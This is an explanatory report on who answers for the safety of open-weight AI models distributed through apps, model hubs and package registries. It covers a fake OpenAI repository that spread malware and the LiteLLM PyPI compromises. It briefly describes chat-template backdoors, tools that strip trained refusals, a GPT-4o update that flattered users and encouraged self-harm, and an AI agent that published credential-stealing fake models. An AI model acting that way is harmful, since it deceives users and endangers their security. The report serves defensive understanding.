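# Who is responsible for the safety of open-weight AI models that apps bundle or recommend

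## How an open-weight model reaches the user of an app

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model answers. Most of the best-known chatbots run on their owners' servers, and the owners sell access. Smaller open-weight models can run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection.

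Many apps now build on open-weight models. The app developers, or integrators, rarely train these models themselves. They take a model that a large company trained and either ship it with the app or suggest it to users. Often they use a copy that a third party compressed and a public website hosts. If the copy contains malicious code, or the model misleads people, it is unclear which of these parties should have noticed.

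Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, recommends dividing responsibility along the chain in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Under the guidance, the company that trained the model should have primary responsibility for safety evaluation, with support from adapters and app developers. Hosting sites should moderate what they host, and adapters and app developers should add filters suited to their own use. The guidance is voluntary, and with so many parties sharing responsibility, each can assume another has already done the work.

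### From training to a compressed copy

Gemma 4, a family of models from Google DeepMind, shows the usual route. Google trained it on web documents, code, images and audio. Developers normally follow this first stage with post-training. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes post-training as training on curated examples and human feedback, together with measures to reduce harmful output. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests at this stage, so that behavior is stored in its weights.

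The *Gemma 4 31B* model card, the description page Google DeepMind published with the model, reports few violations of Google's content policies in tests. According to the card, the company ran all these tests without safety filters, so the results describe the model alone. They cannot cover copies that other people made afterwards.

Google published the weights on 2 April 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. It released them on Hugging Face, among other places. Hugging Face is the largest model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads on the site and found a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users. Some intermediaries quantize models, and others fine-tune them, which means training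 a finished model further to change how it behaves.

Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that the model fits on ordinary devices. Google says that Gemma 4 E4B, a size meant for laptops and good phones, needs about 17.9 GB of memory at the standard 16 bits per parameter and about 4.5 GB at 4 bits. The conversion program divides the parameters into small blocks, replaces each parameter with a short code (4 bits allow sixteen codes), and stores a scale for each block. Multiplying a code by its block's scale gives roughly the original number. The program looks for scales that keep the error small, but some error remains, and Google warns that compressing a finished model can lower its quality. Google therefore also offers its own 4-bit files, made from versions it trained to tolerate the rounding.

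Apps and users can also get the model from sources other than Google. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, publishes its own compressed copies of Gemma 4. NobodyWho, which makes software for running models inside apps, re-hosts an Unsloth build. Redistributors can also change how a model answers without retraining it. BatiAI's *Gemma 4 E2B* comes with BatiAI's own standing instruction and a temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, of 0.7 instead of the 1.0 Google recommends. The change is probably harmless, but a user who thinks of the download as "Gemma" has no particular reason to look for it.

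### What the file contains, and what a hash proves

Most compressed models for personal computers come as GGUF files, which consist of a short header, a block of metadata, and the parameters. The metadata includes the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into one continuous text with markers for who is speaking. The template is necessary because a language model only continues a text. An app runs it each time someone adds a message. Gemma 4's template is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*.

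*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that rewriting the template takes only standard editing tools and no access to the training equipment. Because the template shapes everything the model reads, an altered one can change the model's answers without any change to the parameters Google released.

The template can also be wrong with no attacker involved. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user who had noticed models behaving oddly examined a compressed Gemma 4 and found the full template in the file. But when the user fetched the model through Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, Hugging Face supplied a 159-byte substitute. Hugging Face's documentation explains that for Ollama users the site picks a template from a list of common ones, guided by the template in the file. A reply in the thread blamed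 this step, not the person who had compressed the model. The thread is good evidence of a mismatch but weak evidence of harm, because nobody there measured the effect on the model's answers.

The same case shows the limits of a file hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, so anyone can check whether a download is identical to the published file by comparing their hashes. In the forum case, the hub listed separate hashes for the model and the substitute template. A user who checked both would have found both correct, because a matching hash confirms that the download is the file that was published, but not that somebody chose the right file to publish.

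A cryptographic signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these files. Compressing a model changes its bytes and therefore its hash, so the original developer's signature no longer matches the file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that whoever compressed the model can sign the result, but that this signature proves only where the copy came from. A dishonest redistributor could validly sign a sabotaged copy.

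### Bundling, recommending and loading your own

Users mostly find these files through a model catalogue, the list of models that an app or a local runner offers. In Ollama, one short command downloads Gemma 4, and users get the E4B size unless they specify another. Ollama's catalogue page for Gemma 4 shows 28.5 million downloads. The *gemma-4-e4b* page in the catalogue of LM Studio, another local runner, shows 7 million.

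An integrator can bring a model to its users in three ways, and they differ in how much the integrator controls.

**Bundling** means shipping the model with the app. The integrator picks the exact file, can test it, and knows that every user of a given app version has it. Size is the main obstacle. Google's smallest text-only build of Gemma 4 takes 0.84 GB of memory, which an app can plausibly include, but the larger builds would be too big for most installers.

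**Recommending** means listing a model, suggesting it or making it the default download. Ollama works this way. Its installer includes no models, according to Google's instructions, and the user downloads one afterwards. If an app stores the expected hash of the model file, it can reject any other file. If it stores only a name such as "gemma4:latest", the catalogue's operator chooses which file that name refers to and can change it later. PocketLLM, an Android app, keeps a curated set of compressed models in its own Hugging Face repository, which gives it nearly as much control as bundling without making the app larger.

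**Loading your own model** leaves the choice to the user. Ollama allows this too, since it will run any GGUF model on Hugging Face if the user types its address. The integrator cannot test a model it has never seen, but it still controls the software around the model, including what warnings appear and whether the model can open files or reach the internet.

If the app goes through an app store, the store reviews it before release. The package that the developer submits includes any bundled model but not models that the app downloads after installation.

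| Actor | Can see | Can change | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Google) | Its training data and tests; public download counts | The weights before release; later versions | Its own download pages |
| Fine-tuner or quantizer (Unsloth, BatiAI) | The released weights and documentation | Weights, precision, template, default settings | Its own copies |
| Model hub (Hugging Face) | Uploaded files, accounts, downloads | What it serves alongside a file, such as a template | Any repository it hosts |
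| Model catalogue (Ollama) | The files it lists, downloads | Which file a name delivers, and with what settings | Its listing |
| Integrator | The file; answers in its own tests | Choice of model, instructions, filters | The model, in the app's next version |
| App store | The app as submitted | Nothing in the model | The app's listing |
| User | The answers | Anything on the device | Their own copy |

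Google knows how it trained Gemma 4 but does not know which copy a given person is running. An integrator that bundles the model chooses the copy, so it knows exactly which one its users have, but it knows only what Google has published about the training.

### A genuine file and a well-behaved model

People who ask whether a model is "safe" usually want to know either whether the file is the one its maker released, free of malicious code, or how the model behaves, including whether it is honest. Hashes, signatures and malware scanners help check the file. Checking the model's behaviour requires behavioural evaluation, in which somebody puts questions to the model and judges its answers.

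A model file can be authentic and free of malware but still behave in ways that don't suit the app. Dolphin is a family of models whose creator removes the refusals that other developers trained in. Venice.ai commissioned one of them, Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, which is based on a model by the French developer Mistral. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that it refuses 2.2% of requests. Someone who downloads it from its maker and compares hashes should get an exact match, and a malware scanner won't flag the missing refusals because they aren't malware. The model is plainly wrong for a children's homework helper, but an adult novelist might choose it because it rarely refuses. Whether its behaviour is suitable therefore depends on the app, while the results of the file checks do not.

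10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to a model with its safeguards stripped out. The Dolphin family powers 30% of them, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's catalogue, where one command installs it. The evidence is indirect. Ollama is mentioned in 43% of the app descriptions, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The growth in apps also began as Ollama matured and before the supply of stripped models surged. If this explanation is right, a catalogue listing strongly influences which models people run, and recommending a model has more effect than it seems.

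Dishonesty is harder to spot than missing refusals, and the original developer can introduce it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Checking that the model file was authentic would not have revealed the problem, because the faulty version came from OpenAI itself.

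### Why nobody can recall a released model

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, and that no reliable method exists to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. A downloaded model is an ordinary file that runs offline without needing the developer's permission. Taking down the download page can still slow the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes, and a developer can try to make a bad model obsolete by publishing a better one.

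Redistribution makes the copies even harder to track down. For each stripped model that 10a Labs counted, there were on average 2.4 compressed copies, under other accounts and in other formats. One account, Triangle104, had published 936 of these copies. Its profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but that does not remove copies of the same models from other accounts, Ollama or people's own disks.

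Fixes also have trouble reaching every copy of a model. A file history collected by the security company Palo Alto Networks shows that Google's updated chat template was added to Unsloth's copy of Gemma 4 on 24 July 2026. Anyone who had already downloaded or re-hosted an earlier Unsloth build would need to update separately. Faults spread more easily. An automated message on Google's own model page, *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, describes template code that may trap the model in repetitive loops. The sender found that code in Google's template and in several third-party copies, but had reproduced the loops only on one modified version, in 4 of 12 runs. An integrator that bundles its model comes closest to being able to recall it, since an app update can replace the file, but only for people who install the update.

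The developer's other protections don't come with the weights either. A company that runs its own model typically screens requests and answers with separate filtering programs on its servers, and it can suspend customers who break its rules. Some developers publish filters for others to use, such as Meta's Llama Guard, but the integrator has to install them. Casper and colleagues describe switching off such external tools as trivial for anyone who has the model. The UK AI Security Institute still considers them worthwhile against accidents and unskilled misuse, which are probably most of the risks a small app faces.

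The refusals that Google trained into Gemma 4 come with the weights, at least until someone removes them. Removing them once took expertise, but since late 2025 a tool named Heretic has made it possible with a single command. 10a Labs found that the number of new models with their refusals removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Every request to a closed model passes through its developer's servers, so the developer "can see who is using it for what", as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point puts it. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that companies that release open weights have no idea how people use them. Usually the integrator doesn't know either. PocketLLM promises that no data goes to the cloud, which is much of the reason to want such an app, so its developer will learn of a dangerous or false answer only if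 a user reports it.

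## A fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face: what a model hub checks

In early May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. A repository is the folder in which an account publishes a model's files. OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter at openai/privacy-filter. The fake, at Open-OSS/privacy-filter, installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The security company HiddenLayer found it on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

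The attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. They changed only the instructions, which told users to download the whole repository and run a script (start.bat on Windows, loader.py on Mac or Linux). The loader first printed fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary program for loading a model. Then a function whose name suggested an integrity check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command led, through two more downloads, to a program that collected saved passwords, browser sessions, Discord logins and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed silently.

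Hugging Face's counters showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both figures. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-like patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Some of the downloads were probably automated too, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the script.

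Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. By then, a nearly identical loader had been on the site for almost two weeks, in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names, a term an integrator would search for to find a compressed model.

### What would have exposed the fake

An integrator in a hurry would have seen a familiar model name, OpenAI's own description, a working link to OpenAI's documentation and the top place on the trending list. The attackers could copy or fake all of these, but they could not publish from OpenAI's account. The simplest check was therefore the account name, which is the first half of the model's address. An integrator who followed the link from OpenAI's website or Hugging Face profile would have reached the real model.

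Hugging Face helps with this check by verifying some accounts. It told Forbes that it had verified the profiles of big companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia since 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository*. Researchers had found fake accounts in the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and Ericsson. One model falsely attributed to the genetic testing company 23andMe had thousands of downloads before anyone noticed that it searched for cloud passwords. But verifying big companies helps less when an integrator wants a compressed copy, because many of the accounts that publish them belong to individuals or small firms.

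The file list was a second clue, because a model's weights don't need a start.bat. An integrator who downloaded only the weights and opened them with software it already had would never have run the loader. Comparing the weights' hash with OpenAI's would not have been enough, since the malware came in through a separate script.

### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change, according to *Malware Scanning*. Scanned files get a badge, either "ok" or "infected". A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If a scanner finds an unsafe file, visitors to the repository see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it.

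Hugging Face runs two of the scans itself. One uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. The other checks files saved in pickle, a common format for Python data and the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit. A pickle file contains instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file, so the file's creator can make it run almost any code. The scan reads the instructions without carrying them out, lists the outside functions they call, and highlights the suspicious ones.

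Other companies also help check files. Cisco supplies an updated ClamAV engine to scan every public file on the hub. Protect AI's scanner looks for attacks that use pickle and other file formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. The hub also compares files in more than 2.2 million public repositories with VirusTotal's large malware database, according to Carreira and Quintero's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*.

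Hugging Face warns in *Pickle Scanning* that its scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. It recommends loading models only from people and organizations the user trusts. Uploaders can sign their changes, which shows a file's origin but not its safety. Hugging Face also suggests avoiding pickle, for example by using safetensors, a simpler format that stores the weights without any code to run.

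Outsiders have shown several times that malicious files get through:

- The security firm Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository and no scanner flagged it, according to *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).
- In an earlier case, attackers compressed two malicious models with 7z instead of the usual ZIP. Protect AI and ClamAV found no problem, and Hugging Face's own scanner apparently did not recognize the file as a pickle, as heise online reported in *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform*.
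- In November 2026 the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models that stole credentials. One of them contained no weights at all and drew no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

The fake Privacy Filter was also difficult for scanners because the program that stole the passwords was never in the repository. A scan of the files could at most have found the code that fetched it.

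Apps that run models on phones and laptops mostly use GGUF files, which avoid the pickle problem but can still be malicious. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a security researcher known as Root0ne scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, all with GGUF files. Two of them had a Windows program hidden after the model's last parameter, in a part of the file that model-loading software doesn't read. The researcher also found tampered chat templates. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available on Ollama.

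Five in more than three million is a very low rate, but the scan could find only tricks the researcher knew to look for, in repositories still public that day. A low average rate is also little reassurance when attackers can push a single fake to the top of the trending list.

### Flagged models in other people's software

A warning on a web page helps only if developers see it and act on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens to models after a scanner flags them. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026 and searched GitHub for code that mentioned them by their exact names. They also used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and Spaces (small web apps that Hugging Face hosts) that referred to them.

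| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Further fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 models. Only four of those had moved to safetensors, and the scanner had not covered most of the 24.

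Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how developers load these models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, and converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program. They then used an algorithm to find the most common structures around the model's name. None of these included a hash check or any other test of where the model came from. Any conditions in the code selected which model to load or checked whether a copy was already on the disk.

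The researchers also found 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that exposed the program to the model's flaw. In 533 of them, opening the file could run hidden code. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of these cases, and in the other 261 the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard.

The 5,040 projects are not necessarily compromised, because a mention in the code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and scanners sometimes flag harmless files. The model with the most mentions, 976, is a test file that Hugging Face made, and developers use it mainly in automated tests. The algorithm searched for common patterns, so it could have missed a hash check that only a few developers wrote. The close analysis covered only Python code, so its findings may not apply to phone apps that load GGUF files.

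The study is more convincing on why the warnings have so little effect. A developer typically writes the model's name into a line of code, and a download function fetches the files. The warning stays on the web page, which the developer may never open again. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the download function itself should show the warning or ask for approval, much as existing tools alert developers to known flaws in ordinary software packages. In the meantime, Hugging Face's documentation recommends reviewing a repository's code and pinning the download to one specific version, so that later changes aren't downloaded unnoticed. A small team can manage both, but the download process doesn't require them.

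### What a clean scan leaves open

None of the scanners listed in Hugging Face's security documentation tests how a model behaves, so a model that invents drug doses could earn an "ok" badge on every file. Sonatype's *AI Model Security* similarly says that a model without malware may still have been trained on harmful or deliberately misleading material.

Protect AI's database comes closest to covering behaviour. One of its categories is for models whose structure someone has altered so that a particular input triggers manipulated answers. But this check also looks for traces in the file, and ordinary training can make a model dishonest without leaving any, because it changes only the values of the model's weights.

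### Models with their safeguards removed

Hugging Face's content policy governs what a model may do. It restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", as well as content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It also prohibits schemes to manipulate the site's statistics, such as offering rewards for likes. Hugging Face can remove content or disable access to it, and it reserves the right to judge new risks case by case. It relies partly on users to flag violations, through a feature it describes in *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

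These rules were easy to apply to the fake Privacy Filter, but they are much harder to apply to models that no longer refuse dangerous requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. The tags show that somebody removed a model's refusals, but not that the model is good at hacking, so the number of dangerous models is probably much smaller.

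Some open-weight models are capable, however. In September Anthropic tested one, GLM-5.3, and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request when its safeguards were removed.

The policy depends on what a model is designed for, which a lack of refusals doesn't establish. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader still offers another version without those words in its name, though users must accept conditions before downloading it. If the name was the reason for the removal, an uploader could get around the rule by choosing a blander one. Hugging Face doesn't seem to apply even that test consistently, because Stokel-Walker found other models on the site that were openly advertised for attacks. The creators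 of one claimed to have tested its ability to produce ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

Supporters of these models argue that removing refusals doesn't give a model a criminal purpose. "It turns a model into an answering machine," said Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the removal tool Heretic. He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that security professionals can use such models to investigate flaws. Attackers have no reason to respect a refusal, so a security professional whose model refuses to discuss an attack is at a disadvantage.

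Woodward still thinks Hugging Face should reconsider. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees that as different from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like a middle way that lets people customize models without removing nearly all their limits.

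Weidmann's claim about demand is hard to check. The 1,643 apps that 10a Labs counted suggest that the audience extends well beyond researchers, although many of those users may just want fiction or frank answers. Woodward's distinction seems to matter most for unskilled attackers, who gain the most from a finished download. Hugging Face could ask for identification only for downloads of the most capable of these models, which would keep them available to security professionals. An integrator should not treat a listing on the hub as a judgement that a model suits its users.

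### Nvidia's planned purchase

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which sets these rules, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he gave no details. More money could pay for better scanning, or for the behavioural tests that the hub's scanners don't run.

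The purchase would also create a conflict of interest. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data there. As the owner, it would moderate and rank its competitors' models alongside its own. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* pointed out that Nvidia would also learn early which models developers are downloading. Integrators would have another reason to be careful about relying on the trending list.

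The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarized in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The purchase had not closed as of 4 December 2026. The companies still aimed to close it in the first half of 2027 and needed regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

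## The LiteLLM compromise on PyPI: what a package registry vouches for

An app that uses an AI model also depends on code that other people wrote. Its developer usually installs that code in packages, which are bundles of reusable code, from a package registry. A registry is a public site where anyone can download packages with an install command. Most AI developers work in Python, whose main registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI).

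In 2026 attackers twice used PyPI to spread malware through LiteLLM, a package that lets developers call more than 100 AI models through one interface. A server that runs LiteLLM often holds the access keys for every AI service its owner pays for, which makes the package a valuable target. It is also installed 15 to 20 million times in a typical week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on the first attack.

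Developers create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day. To find malware among them, PyPI relies heavily on outside security researchers, who scan packages and report their findings, and on a button that lets any user report a project. It has more control over who can upload. Publishers have had to use two-factor authentication since the start of 2024, and an upload needs credentials for the project. In effect, PyPI vouches that a file came from somebody with the credentials to publish under that name, but not that the code is safe.

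### The stolen token

The March attack began with Trivy, a separate program that scans software for security flaws. Attackers had released a malicious version by 19 March, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated process that tests, builds and publishes new versions. The pipeline installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The malicious Trivy exposed LiteLLM's PyPI token, a long password that lets a program upload releases without anyone logging in, so two-factor authentication could not stop attackers who had the token.

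On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they apparently bypassed the company's release process and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. The public source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a developer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

Version 1.82.7 hid the malware in the code for LiteLLM's server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even if someone installed LiteLLM but never used it. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a web address that LiteLLM did not own.

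A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the malware again and started another copy, until one developer's computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM, and FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, published his findings on its website. Someone had also reported the malware on LiteLLM's GitHub page, but the owner's account closed the report as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts as well.

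PyPI received 13 reports, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. It quarantined the package, which stops further installs, 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI keeps the upload records and imposed the quarantine. Still, LiteLLM told everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 that day to check their systems.

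Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, the two PyPI staff who worked with LiteLLM on the response, are funded by an outside organization, Alpha-Omega. PyPI is free to use, and much of its security depends on sponsors and volunteers.

### Pinning and waiting

A developer can avoid a malicious new release by pinning an exact version. Without a pin, the install command normally fetches the newest version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned. PyPI based this on the 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions during the attack, compared with the roughly 258,000 installs it would have expected at the usual rate of about 1,700 a minute. The estimate is rough, since automated systems may download a package many times, but it suggests that many projects accept new code without anyone looking at it.

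PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists every package an app uses, with its version and hash. The hash ties each pinned version to one exact file, but it has to come from a release the developer already trusts, because a malicious release has a matching hash too. LiteLLM's container image (a ready-to-run copy of its server) had pinned packages and was not affected by the March attack. If the release pipeline had also pinned Trivy to an older version, the attackers would probably not have got the token.

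PyPI also suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in, say, the past three days. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM and telnyx, another package hit by the same campaign, within four hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. But a cooldown delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them. It also depends on somebody else installing the package first and noticing the malware. In March, noticing it might have taken much longer without the memory bug.

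Both measures cost a small team almost nothing.

### Trusted publishing and attestations

Trusted publishing lets a project release packages without keeping a permanent token. The project's maintainers tell PyPI which automated workflow may publish its releases, for example one defined by a particular file in its GitHub repository. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a digital credential. PyPI checks the credential and gives the workflow a token that works only briefly and only for that project.

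LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack. If it had done so earlier, there would have been no long-lived token to steal. The malicious Trivy might still have obtained a temporary token if it had run in the same job that published releases, so scanning and publishing are best kept apart. LiteLLM has since separated its release process.

Trusted publishing also lets PyPI offer attestations. According to PyPI, an attestation is a signed statement that links a file on PyPI to the repository and workflow that published it, and to the exact version of the repository's code. PyPI rejects any attestation it cannot verify.

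The signatures come from Sigstore, a free public signing service. Older systems required each developer to guard a secret key for years, and anyone who stole the key could sign as that developer. Sigstore instead ties each signature to an identity, such as a GitHub workflow. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* sets out most of the process:

1. The workflow creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public, and sends the public key to Sigstore together with its credential from GitHub.
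2. Sigstore checks the credential and issues a certificate, valid for a short time, which states that this key belongs to this workflow.
3. The workflow uses the private key to sign a statement containing the package's file name and hash. It then has no further use for the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to alter old ones.

To check the package later, someone compares its hash with the one in the statement, verifies the signature, and looks at which workflow the certificate names. The log shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. A project can also search the log for signatures made in its name that it doesn't recognize.

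The March attackers uploaded their files directly, so they could not have produced an attestation from LiteLLM's workflow. If LiteLLM's earlier releases had carried attestations, a release without one would have been suspicious, but someone would still have had to check. When PyPI launched attestations in November 2024, the standard installers did not check them, and Trail of Bits acknowledged that attestations protect nobody unless someone checks them. Trail of Bits was working on an add-on to do this in pip, the most common installer. In the longer term, it wants installers to record who signed a package and stop if the signer changes or the signature disappears.

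Adoption was modest at that point. Trail of Bits counted 19,578 projects registered for trusted publishing, 15,693 of which had used it. Only 18 of the 360 most-downloaded packages had attestations, although about two-thirds of the 360 had not released anything since attestations became available. These figures are two years old and are probably higher now, because projects that publish through the standard GitHub workflow produce attestations automatically.

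### The second attack

On 21 October, attackers compromised LiteLLM in roughly the way that Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing product, had said trusted publishing would prevent. The company behind LiteLLM had already adopted trusted publishing, moved its releases to a separate repository and begun signing its container images, according to 박 (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a post on a Korean developer forum. Mozilla.ai's article, *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, written after March, claimed that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that nobody could use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package this way.

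*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. LiteLLM removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to get into the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The attacker then used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

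The attacker then tried to make LiteLLM's release process build from a malicious repository. The change needed approvals the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn off that requirement. Normally, a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to get fixes out faster, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another. Wang notes that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway.

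LiteLLM said its pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malware. It stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted some 49,000 downloads, and that the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

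LiteLLM's public source code was again clean. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how the security company SafeDep compared every file in the released source archive with the code on GitHub. One configuration file in the archive had an extra line that made the build program include a folder called "cook", which held the malware and was absent from GitHub.

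| Defence | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning an earlier version and its hash | Protects the user | Protects the user |
| Waiting three days to install | Protects the user | Protects the user |
| Trusted publishing | Would have left no long-lived PyPI token to steal | In place, but did not stop the attack |
| Checking attestations | Would have helped only if earlier releases had them | Unlikely to help, because the approved pipeline made the release |
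| Comparing the package with its public source | Reveals the malware | Reveals the malware |

Comparing packages with their source works well but takes effort, and an app may depend on hundreds of packages. For most small teams, pinning and waiting are more realistic.

A valid signature therefore shows which workflow produced a file, but the October attack shows that the workflow can produce malware. Sigstore also doesn't establish which registry delivered the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) points out that if a developer uploads one signed package to two registries, the signatures are identical.

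That gap matters when a company keeps private packages on its own registry. An attacker can publish a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry, and a badly configured installer will download the attacker's version. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan showed that this worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organizations. McCann, who works for a software company, proposes that registries add their own signatures and that installers reject packages from the wrong registry. Requiring the company's signature would be simpler and would stop many of these attacks, because the attacker cannot sign as the company's workflow.

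### Code packages and model weights

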